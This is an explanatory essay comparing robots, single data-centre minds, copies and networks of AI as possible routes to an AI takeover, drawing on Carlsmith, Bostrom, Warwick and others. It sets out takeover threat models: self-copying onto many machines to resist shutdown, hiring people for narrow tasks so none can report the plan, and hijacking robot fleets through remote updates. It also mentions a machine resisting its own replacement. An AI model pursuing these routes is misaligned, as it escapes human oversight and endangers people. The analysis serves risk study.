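# Robots, networks or living systems: which form of advanced AI would pose the greatest threat

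## What "form" means and how threats can be compared

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Films usually give such an AI a metal body. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that safety researchers have mostly considered a single powerful program and argues that groups of systems are also a concern. Other scenarios involve machines that build copies of themselves, or computers that contain living nerve cells. These scenarios differ in form, meaning what an AI runs on, how its thinking is divided into parts, and what it acts through.

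Suppose a company has trained one large model. The result is a file of numbers called weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run a copy. The company runs the model in four ways. It installs the model on a computer inside a walking robot. It runs the model as one long process in a data centre. It starts a thousand copies in the same building, gives each a piece of a large job and lets them exchange messages. It also connects the model to an online market where AI agents from many firms, most of them running quite different models, buy and sell work. Tomašev and colleagues would call this market a patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it could do any task that humans routinely do, but no single member could do them all.

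The weights are identical in all four cases, so any difference in danger comes from the arrangement around them. That arrangement has three parts. The substrate is the physical material that does the computing. In these cases it is silicon chips, though living neurons are another candidate. The organisation is how the thinking is divided, whether into one process, many copies or many different systems. The effectors are whatever the AI uses to change the physical world, including robots, factories and people it pays or persuades.

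| Case | Substrate | Organisation | Effectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained robot | Chips inside the body | One mind | Its own limbs |
| One process in a data centre | A hall of chips | One mind | Any machine or person it can reach online |
| A thousand copies | A hall of chips | Many copies of one model | Any machine or person they can reach online |
| A market of different systems | Chips in many firms' buildings | Many unlike systems | Whatever the member firms and their customers operate |
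| Remote-controlled humanoid | A hall of chips | One mind | A robot body, and perhaps thousands more |

Everyday talk doesn't separate the three parts of form. Asking whether robots, networks or living systems would be worst compares an effector (robots) with an organisation (networks) and a substrate (living systems). A single AI could combine all three, as a network of copies that runs partly on neurons and acts through robots.

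The remote-controlled humanoid is the case most likely to mislead, because it may look exactly like a self-contained robot. Both have arms, cameras and a battery, but the self-contained robot carries its controlling intelligence on board, while the humanoid receives instructions by radio from a model that may be 500 kilometres away. If soldiers jam the radio, the humanoid stops or falls back on simple routines, but a self-contained robot can keep walking. If they destroy the humanoid, the model in the data centre loses one of perhaps ten thousand robots it controls. Destroying the self-contained robot ends that running copy of its model, though the weights may survive elsewhere. Designs in between are possible, with balance and reflexes handled on board and planning done in the data centre. A practical way to classify these machines is by what they can still do when the radio link drops.

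Effectors can be people as well as machines. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to use human labour. It also lists control of automated factories, laboratories, vehicles, weapons and power grids. Tomašev and colleagues consider a group of AI agents that hires people only for narrow specialist work or physical tasks, while the agents alone choose the objectives. An AI that controls no robots could therefore have more physical reach than a strong robot.

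### Agents and takeover

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Carlsmith uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also use a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carry them out. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this definition, but a thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that only writes an excellent business plan on request. Being an agent is not enough to make a system dangerous in the relevant way, since AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the game. Carlsmith worries about agents with what he terms strategic awareness, whose models are broad enough to represent the effects of gaining more computing power or preventing humans from switching them off.

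He also allows that one agent may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans on its own. This matters when comparing forms of AI, because we can't determine the number of agents by counting programs. The thousand copies in the data centre might be a thousand agents working for the same employer, or they might work together so closely that an observer would predict their behaviour better by treating them as one agent.

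Takeover is narrower than loss of control, a term writers use for very different things. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions cover any loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others apply only when there is no clear path to regaining control. It proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Takeover belongs at the irreversible end of that range. Carlsmith thinks AI could well misbehave in ways that cost a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, without going on to permanently disempower nearly everyone.

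A takeover could also happen without a single winner. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have little say over their own future, even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems that compete and bargain with one another could leave humans in a similar position.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate, distinguished three kinds, and each brings a different form to mind.

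EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Carlsmith gives one reason to take the idea seriously. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Component speed alone does not determine how fast a whole system reasons, however. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, mentions being tiny or virtual as ways to cope. The idea suggests a single mind in a data centre and fits a robot badly, because a robot's arm takes about as long to lift a crate however fast the robot thinks.

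EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Its natural forms are many copies of one model or a network of different models. Companies are a familiar, weaker example. The explanatory article *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that a firm can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such jobs can be divided into tasks that individual people can do.

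Many jobs do not divide easily among workers. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expected groups to struggle most where the parts of a problem depend on one another and nobody can check the steps separately. Pollock's reading notes on *Superintelligence* reproduce a passage in which Bostrom suggests that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs may be like this. How much larger numbers help is an open question even for humans. One reader of the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems, and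 nobody in the exchange had data that could separate the two explanations.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals, which more time or more animals would not close. People tend to picture a single, tightly integrated mind, because the advantage is supposed to lie in thoughts that no group of lesser minds could produce together.

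These pairings are loose. A company could run ten thousand copies of a model that was both very fast and qualitatively superior, and the result would be superintelligent in all three senses. The guide treats Bostrom's kinds as ways for an intelligence to be better, and leaves open many other ways in which systems might differ. It also explains that Bostrom's kinds differ in direct reach, because each is good at different tasks to begin with, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. A form that starts out weak at some kinds of thinking may not stay weak if humans leave it running long enough.

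### Threat as two chances multiplied

A form can be terrifying and still deserve little worry, if nobody is likely to build it. "Greatest threat" therefore has to combine two quantities:

threat of a form = chance that it arises × chance that it takes control if it does

The threat from a form of AI depends on both its chance of arising and its chance of taking control if it does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose form A has a 2% chance of arising by some date and, if it arises, a 50% chance of taking control. Form B has a 60% chance of arising and a 5% chance of taking control. The threat from A is 0.02 × 0.50, or 1%, and the threat from B is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. Once it exists, A is ten times as likely as B to take control, yet it poses a third of the threat. Even if A were certain to take control once it existed, its threat would be only 2%, still below B's. A cheap new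 way of building A could change the order, because A would pose the greater threat if its chance of arising passed 6%.

Carlsmith's own estimate has the same structure with more steps. He gives the probability of each step happening by 2070, given that the earlier ones have happened: people can build strategically aware agents with advanced abilities (65%); they have strong incentives to do so (80%); safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40%); some of the unsafe ones seek power in highly damaging ways (65%); this grows into the disempowerment of nearly all humans (40%); and the outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

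He asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. An argument with many steps can also make the total artificially low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. If one careful author's estimate for AI in general can vary that much, separate percentages for robots, copies and networks would be mostly meaningless. It is more realistic to rank the forms and give reasons that a reader can dispute.

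Carlsmith also holds that the main routes to power work in roughly similar ways whether there is one dominant AI system or many competing ones. In either case, he thinks the human position looks tenuous if the most capable systems mostly seek power and also drive most economic and scientific growth. A sceptic could conclude that form hardly matters. That seems right about the overall level of danger, but forms could still differ in how well they use a given route. For example, a thousand copies can look for money and spare chips in a thousand places on the same afternoon, which a robot working alone cannot do.

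### Six tests

Carlsmith describes eleven factors that could decide whether an AI's bid for power succeeds, including secrecy, hacking, computing resources, automated infrastructure, human labour and coordination between copies. Most fit under five headings, and a sixth covers how likely each form of AI is to arise.

1. Likelihood of arising: a form that nobody has the means or motive to build adds almost nothing to the threat.
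2. Capability: an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large human organisations with good technology, including AI systems on their side.
3. Unity of purpose: parts with different goals can obstruct one another, or side with humans.
4. Physical reach: lasting control over the future requires control over power stations, chip factories and weapons, or over the people who run them.
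5. Speed of growth: the faster a system gains copies, chips or machines, the less time humans have to notice a failure and correct it.
6. Resistance to detection and shutdown: every other advantage disappears if someone can find the system and switch it off.

The likelihood that a form will arise is one of the two factors multiplied together, and the remaining tests all bear on the other. The scores on these tests can't simply be added up, because a high score on one doesn't make up for a fatal weakness on another. For example, a system with ten thousand robots could still be shut down if it depended on a single unguarded power switch.

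The same trait can also help a form of AI on one test and hurt it on another. Factories give an AI reach, but Carlsmith notes that manufacturing needs large, noticeable infrastructure, and that a single semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Growing through new hardware is therefore slow and hard to hide. An AI that copies itself onto existing computers avoids both problems. He points out that a laboratory can simply shut down an AI it catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but that an AI already copied onto an unknown number of machines around the world might be very difficult to eradicate.

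Copying may also make AI systems more united. Bostrom used the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the quarrels that slow human organisations. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect agents that share a base model to conflict less. Evidence is needed to show whether real copies cooperate this well.

Capability is the hardest of the six to isolate because it contributes to the others. A persuasive enough system can get people to give it physical reach, and a careful enough one can avoid notice. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also connects loss of control with the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. To compare forms fairly, we have to assume models of similar quality, as in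 the company's four ways of running one set of weights, and then ask what the form adds or takes away. We also have to assume the same opponents. Carlsmith expects defences to improve as people use AI for monitoring and security, so a form that could take control of a badly defended world might fail a few years later without having become any weaker.

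## Self-contained robots

The oldest picture of an AI takeover is a revolt by robots. In the strict version of this hypothesis, the dangerous AI is a self-contained robot, or an army of them, each running its own AI on board. A looser version includes any takeover in which robots do the fighting, even if a data centre commands them by radio. Evidence that robots can fight therefore does not show that the dangerous AI would run inside them.

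### From *R.U.R.* to *March of the Machines*

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Its robots are artificial workers that grow steadily more capable, revolt and kill most of humanity. The revolt also destroys the secret of how to make more robots, so they face extinction themselves. An AI that got rid of its human workforce too early would have the same problem.

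In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to eventually surpass and replace humans. He was fairly cheerful about this because he regarded them as our descendants. He also observed that it is easier to make a computer do well on adult intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, counts against the hypothesis that robots would pose the greatest threat. If it holds, an AI may be able to plan a takeover well before engineers can build a body capable of carrying it out.

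Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was much gloomier. His book *March of the Machines* came out in March 1997, and a day later Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, set out its reasoning for a wider audience. With one premise filled in from Christopher's interview *Kevin Warwick*, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster.
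2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans, even if they never think as we do and never become conscious.
3. Intelligence leads to dominance when it comes with the power to act.
4. Humans will give intelligent machines that power, above all for military and commercial reasons.
5. By then, humans will depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.
6. The machines will therefore most likely end up in charge.

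Much of the argument depends on what "intelligence" means. Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the book's revised edition, noticed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate. That makes premise 1 true almost by definition, but it also means that victories at chess or good exam results do not support premise 2. The premises also leave out a motive, because a brilliant machine that did not mind being switched off would have no reason to resist. According to Andrew, the threat in the book comes from machines that acquire a goal of self-preservation, by design or by evolution. The claim that machines would acquire this goal is a further assumption that needs its own defence.

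Andrew's main objection is that Warwick compares a machine with an unaided human brain, whereas in a real machine revolt humans would work together with all the machines that had stayed loyal. Andrew thought this made a takeover rather less likely, and the objection seems decisive against a single rogue robot. It is weaker if the loyal machines run the same software as the rebels, since they may all share the same fault.

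Warwick's argument first involves a body at premise 3, and that body need not be humanoid. He thought that networks without physical means could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade. His example of physical power is a network that commands missiles and pilotless fighters. Andrew explains that the book uses "robot" and "machine" interchangeably, even for computer networks, and that the greatest threat may come from networks that trade on the stock market too fast for humans to check. Warwick's argument therefore supports the weaker claim that a dangerous AI needs some way of acting on the world. It gives no special reason to think that self-contained robots are the greatest threat, despite the book's subtitle about a "new race of robots".

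### What a body adds

A body does give an AI some advantages, most obviously direct force. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), a sales sheet for the company's Atlas humanoid, lists the robot as 1.9 metres tall, weighing 90 kg, and able to lift 50 kg briefly or 30 kg for sustained work. A machine like that could cut a cable or stand between an engineer and a power switch, while an AI confined to a server would need somebody willing to do these things for it.

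Robots also remove the need for human helpers, who can refuse, talk to the police or change their minds. Atlas already does some of its own upkeep. When its battery runs low, it walks to a charging station and swaps the battery in three minutes. But people still have to supply the station with electricity and the robot with spare parts. A hundred Atlases in a warehouse could keep running as long as the grid stayed up and nothing important broke.

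The distinctive advantage of self-contained robots is that they can operate without a network. If governments responded to an AI emergency by cutting internet cables and shutting down data centres, these robots might be the only part of a hostile AI system still working after the first day.

Commercial humanoids are not clearly becoming self-contained. Boston Dynamics sells central software for overseeing its robots, and advertises that a skill learned by one Atlas can easily be shared with a customer's whole fleet. People can also operate Atlas through a virtual-reality headset or a tablet. These features are useful to factory owners, who have little reason to buy a robot that nobody can reach remotely. Robots already exist, but a humanoid that has highly capable AI and is cut off from every network has no obvious customer outside the armed forces.

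### Batteries and chips

A robot's running time is the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the company's third humanoid has a battery of 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and runs for five hours at peak performance, which implies a draw of 460 watts. In 2022 Tesla announced a battery of the same capacity for its Optimus humanoid. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, put the robot's consumption at about 100 watts when sitting and 500 watts when walking briskly. Humanoid Hub's *1X NEO*, an unofficial specification list, shows a smaller battery and a running time of four hours for the NEO home robot.

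| Robot | Battery | Power drawn | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, peak performance | 2.3 kWh | 460 W (calculated) | 5 hours |
| Optimus, walking briskly | 2.3 kWh | 500 W | 4.6 hours (calculated) |
| Optimus, sitting | 2.3 kWh | 100 W | 23 hours (calculated) |
| NEO | 0.84 kWh | 210 W (calculated) | 4 hours |

These running times limit what a runaway humanoid could do. NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, so in four hours it could get about 20 km from its charger, or 10 km if it had to come back. An Optimus that stayed still and ran only its computer would last a little under a day. Heavy work cuts Atlas's running time from four hours to two. A robot can plug itself in wherever it finds a socket, but a 90 kg machine that needs mains electricity several times a day is much easier to find than a program on a rented server.

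The same battery has to feed the robot's computer. Tesla, which trains the AI for its cars and humanoids in data centres, said in October 2026 that it was on track for 400 megawatts of training computers by the end of the year, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is as much power as 870,000 Figure 03 robots would draw at peak performance, and most of the robots' power would presumably go to their motors. NEO's chip can perform up to 2,070 trillion very low-precision calculations a second, a lot for a household appliance. Even if the chip used all 210 watts and left nothing for the motors, 400 megawatts could run 1.9 million equally efficient chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

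These ratios exaggerate the difference between a robot's mind and a single model in a data centre, because a data centre of this size trains models and can run a great many copies, each of which needs only a small part of it. A robot can also carry a model that a data centre trained. Physics allows a highly intelligent robot, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The problem for the robot hypothesis is that better chips would also help data centres. Whenever engineers fit what was previously the best model into a humanoid, a data centre can use the same chips to run a larger model or to run the same one faster. On the capability test, a self-contained robot will therefore probably stay behind the best systems of its day.

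### How many humanoids exist

Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia reported in China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a higher total.

Counts for 2026 vary far more. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 for the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) mentions a rival count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped more than 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese industry report that put China's shipments above 40,000. The counts may differ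 partly because they define humanoids differently, since the largest manufacturer, AgiBot, also sells half-sized and wheeled models.

The newest figures are Counterpoint's, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). More than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, and more than 38,000 have shipped since January. Adding Counterpoint's total for 2025 makes about 54,000 in 21 months. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 65,000 per robot. If all the robots ran at once and each drew as much power as a Figure 03, they would use 25 megawatts, about 6% of the power Tesla plans to use for computing.

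Few of these robots do work that an AI would need for a takeover. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Demand for small robots was strong. By the third quarter, according to IT之家, most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. It also isn't always clear how much the robots do unaided. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the doubts about autonomy that arose after one Optimus collapsed.

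These numbers could look small within a few years. Tesla began producing Optimus on its high-volume lines in California in October 2026, though Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company published no unit count and would use the first robots to gather training data. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, roughly twice the 510,000 shipments that IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts worldwide by 2030. Omdia expects 2.6 million a year by 2035. But Musk said production would grow slowly at first, and Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the hands remain the hardest part of the design.

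Even in the fastest of these forecasts, robots spread slowly compared with software, because each one has to be built in a factory. Robots that built more robots would ease that limit, as would swarms of tiny self-copying machines, but no humanoid on sale makes more robots.

### An AI that borrows its bodies

The strongest objection to the robot hypothesis is that a dangerous AI needs no body of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make this case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (2025), on the book's website. They write that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It can pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to do the rest, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison.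 If it wants robots, it can hack them or wait for AI companies to put it in charge of some. It might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

Language models have already influenced what people do. One caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Others planned a storytelling event and invited humans to it. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although it had not been trying to win supporters. These cases show that text on a screen can get people to go somewhere and that some users grow attached to a model. But nobody in them knowingly did anything dangerous or expensive on an AI's behalf, such as helping it seize a power station.

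Whether an AI could rely on many such helpers depends on what they know. Suppose that each person who understands the plan has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. With two helpers, the chance that nobody talks is 98%. With a hundred it falls to 37%, and with a thousand it is about 0.004%. The percentages are invented, but the chance of secrecy does fall steeply as the group grows, so an AI could keep a small conspiracy secret much more easily than a large one.

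Tomašev and colleagues consider an arrangement in which people are hired only for narrow tasks. This is more worrying than a cult of AI worshippers because people who do not understand the plan cannot report it. A courier will deliver a sealed box and an electrician will wire a building without asking who ultimately wants it done. An AI with enough money could employ thousands of people this way. Investigators could still discover the operation without a confession, through its contracts, bank transfers and deliveries, but they would first need a reason to look.

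Many people would stop helping once they found out, and faster if they believed their own lives were at stake. But the police usually know exactly who the crime bosses are, and their organisations keep working anyway because money and fear keep members from leaving. Most bosses, however, built their organisations while they were free and could hurt people in person, whereas an AI would have to start from nothing. Dependence on the AI might matter more than loyalty to it. If hospitals and food deliveries ran on the same AI system, a general refusal to cooperate would hurt the people refusing, as Warwick's fifth premise suggests.

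The laboratory shortcut might take only two assistants to release a disease, but a disease that killed most people would also kill those who run the power stations and chip factories. An AI that depended on these would soon stop working, like the robots in *R.U.R.* that could not make more of themselves. Lasting control therefore seems to require either many people who keep cooperating or enough machines to replace them. Around 54,000 humanoids, many built to entertain visitors, could not do that job. The millions of robot arms already in factories are bolted to the floor and need people to maintain them.

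So bodies still matter late in a takeover, even if an AI could begin one without them, but they need not be self-contained. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a smart enough AI could take over robots built by others, because software seems to hold today's robots back more than hardware does. The difficulty with hands, and Tesla's continuing work on reliability and service life, suggest that hardware is a bigger obstacle than they allow. Their claim that an AI could take control of robots looks stronger. AgiBot made over 43% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and AgiBot and Unitree together made about three-quarters. If these manufacturers can update their robots remotely, an intruder in both companies' systems might reach most of the world's new humanoids. Updates from one source would also give an army of robots a common purpose, which thousands of separately thinking machines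 might lack. The intelligence directing the robots would then be in a data centre.

### Autonomous weapons

The case that robots would pose the greatest threat seems strongest for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. They do not need legs or hands, which removes some of the hardest engineering problems, and their makers intend them to be lethal. They can also do serious harm with very little intelligence. A drone with poor general ability can still destroy vehicles if it can recognise them and fly into them.

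Armies have reasons to build robots that act independently, which a factory owner doesn't want. An enemy can jam a radio link, so a drone that needs permission to act may be useless when it is most needed. Independent weapons can also respond faster. Warwick imagined a defence system that answers an attack with missiles and pilotless fighters before any human acts. If it were intelligent, he argued, it might fire first, particularly if the enemy had a similar system. In that case, switching it off would leave its owners exposed. This is the most convincing form of his fifth premise, because a government that distrusted its own weapons might still fear its neighbour's more.

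A robot force would also remove an old check on power. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or join a coup, and rulers have to take that possibility into account. If robots obeyed whoever held the command codes, that person or program would need far fewer people to cooperate, so there would be less hope of human helpers walking away in time.

An autonomous drone with a fault that makes it treat buses as tanks may kill dozens of people before it crashes or runs out of fuel. If ten thousand drones have the same fault, the result could be among the worst massacres in history, but the drones would not go on to refuel themselves, arrange for new ammunition or govern the city. A takeover needs a command system that chooses when to attack, decides which people to spare, and keeps the factories and fuel depots working.

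The weapons still make that system more dangerous, because without them it would have to find another source of force or rely on money and persuasion. On-board autonomy also makes mistakes harder to undo, because shutting down the command centre may not recall drones already in the air. Designers could reduce this risk by making weapons return or disarm themselves when they lose contact, but an enemy with a jammer could then disarm them too.

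A commander could also outlast its drones. If it lost them, it could order more for as long as factories and people continued to obey it, and it would not need to be anywhere near the fighting. Drones without a commander would go on attacking for hours or perhaps days, until their fuel or batteries ran out.

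## One large mind in a data centre

An AI that commanded an army of drones would probably run in a data centre. According to the single-mind hypothesis, the most dangerous form of AI would be one tightly integrated system running there, with one set of goals. In the classic version, the system improves itself until it is far more capable than anything else in the world, then takes control before any rival can stop it.

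### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) predicted that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They would then spend many times as much to match that of a human baby, and a little more to match that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed the date would be 1978. He also expected robots whose brains would probably be in the main machines, much like a remote-controlled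 humanoid.

I. J. Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and machine intelligence could come to far exceed human intelligence.

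Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, spread the idea in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity. He thought a large computer network might also become superhuman, so even the classic texts were not only about a single machine. Yudkowsky argued that the change could be sudden and would probably go badly. Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

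A takeover of this kind depends on four conditions. AI must be able to do the research that makes AI better. Each improvement must make further improvements easier, by enough to keep the process going. One project must get so far ahead that the others can't catch up in time. Superior intelligence must be enough to win control of factories, weapons and people.

Whether AI self-improvement keeps going depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. Suppose that an improvement worth one unit lets the AI find further improvements worth *r* units, which lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*), which is two units when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth stops only when chips, electricity or ideas run out. Yudkowsky compared this with a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies away if each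 fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. AI could therefore help researchers greatly without causing an explosion. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes, because a round that needs a new data centre takes years and one that needs only new software might take days.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which the two later published as a book. They called the sudden takeoff "foom". According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an online guide to the exchange, they also debated it in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

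According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, with various people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries. Each technology would be a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and then to the railway. If AI develops like this, a single mind cannot easily get far ahead of the rest of the world, because its best ideas will depend on thousands of other contributors, and competitors will copy or buy whatever it adds.

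Yudkowsky replied that an AI could work on AI, whereas a steam engine does not design railways. He also pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet the difference gave humans control of the planet, and chimpanzees did not keep up by trading with them. The main disagreement is over whether better AI comes from many small advances across many firms or from a few insights that one system could exploit alone.

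The following decade did not fully support either Yudkowsky or Hanson. Yudkowsky has since admitted that AI based on deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued against Hanson. That progress was also too fast to be called gradual on Hanson's scale of decades or centuries. But it came from human researchers in competing organisations, before any AI could do much to improve itself.

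### Who has been ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score and tracks which released model holds the record. GPT-4 held it for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026 another 17 models had held the record, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, interpreted this as a sign of much fiercer competition, which would support Hanson's view.

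The record has passed between companies less often than between models. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders from September 2024 to June 2026, ten of the thirteen models are OpenAI's, and most of those replaced an earlier OpenAI model. By the release dates in the table, OpenAI held the record for about 94% of the 21 months before Anthropic took it on 9 June 2026. Google held it twice, for 16 days and 23 days.

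OpenAI's lead was persistent but often small. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were 1.2 points apart, or about a month of progress at the recent rate. Some changes of leader fall within the margin of error. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. So far the evidence favours Hanson on this point, because being first has not prevented others from following, though a laboratory may have a stronger unreleased model.

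A short lead could still become decisive if research sped up. If AI made all research ten times faster, a four-month lead would amount to forty months of progress at the present pace, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the best models of mid-2026. Rivals with the same tools would speed up too, but they would still be that far behind. The past three years show how quickly competitors catch up when people do most of the research, which may be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of it.

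AI progress shows signs of acceleration but little sign of an explosion. Epoch AI found that progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since September 2024 the best scores have followed a fairly straight line. Runaway feedback should bend that line upwards, although nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain in intelligence as a point near the bottom. This steady progress has needed rapidly growing amounts of hardware. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months over the same period.

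The heads of the laboratories are more excited. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say the singularity has begun. According to the article, people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. AI therefore does only part of the work in the loop, and nobody has published a convincing value of *r* for the whole loop.

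"Improves itself" is also slightly misleading, because companies mostly improve AI by training a new model. A model that helps them is therefore working on its own replacement. Good pointed out in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to do this, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. It could also improve by learning from experience, but current models are bad at that. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and saw little evidence that they learned from earlier attempts (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

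Even a large lead in intelligence would not give a single mind control at once. JS Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, complain that predictions of rapid transformation often rest on AI capability alone, without serious analysis of how hard the technology would be to build. A single mind would face the same difficulty as any other AI without a body, because it would have to rely on robots, factories and people.

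### Why one large mind might think better

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run one very large model or several smaller ones that work together. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to expect the large model to be more capable. Its parts are trained together on a single objective, so they work together more efficiently than separate agents do. He thinks this is why a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people cooperating.

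The efficiency comes from training all the parts of the network together. A training algorithm runs the whole network on an example and measures the error in the final answer. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered that error, and adjusts all the weights together. If one part produces signals that another part can't use, the error grows and the algorithm changes both. Separately trained agents haven't been adjusted to each other in this way, so one has to put its thoughts into a message and the other has to work out what the first one meant.

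Messages between agents also carry little information. If a model writes by choosing word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, each piece can carry at most about 17 bits. Inside a large model, one layer might pass 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each to the next, or 160,000 bits. Much of this is redundant, so the real advantage is smaller than the nearly 10,000-fold difference. But an agent that writes a summary must also decide in advance what its reader needs. A chemist may never mention the one observation that would solve an engineer's problem, because neither knows that the other is missing anything. A mind with both sets of knowledge would be more likely to make the connection.

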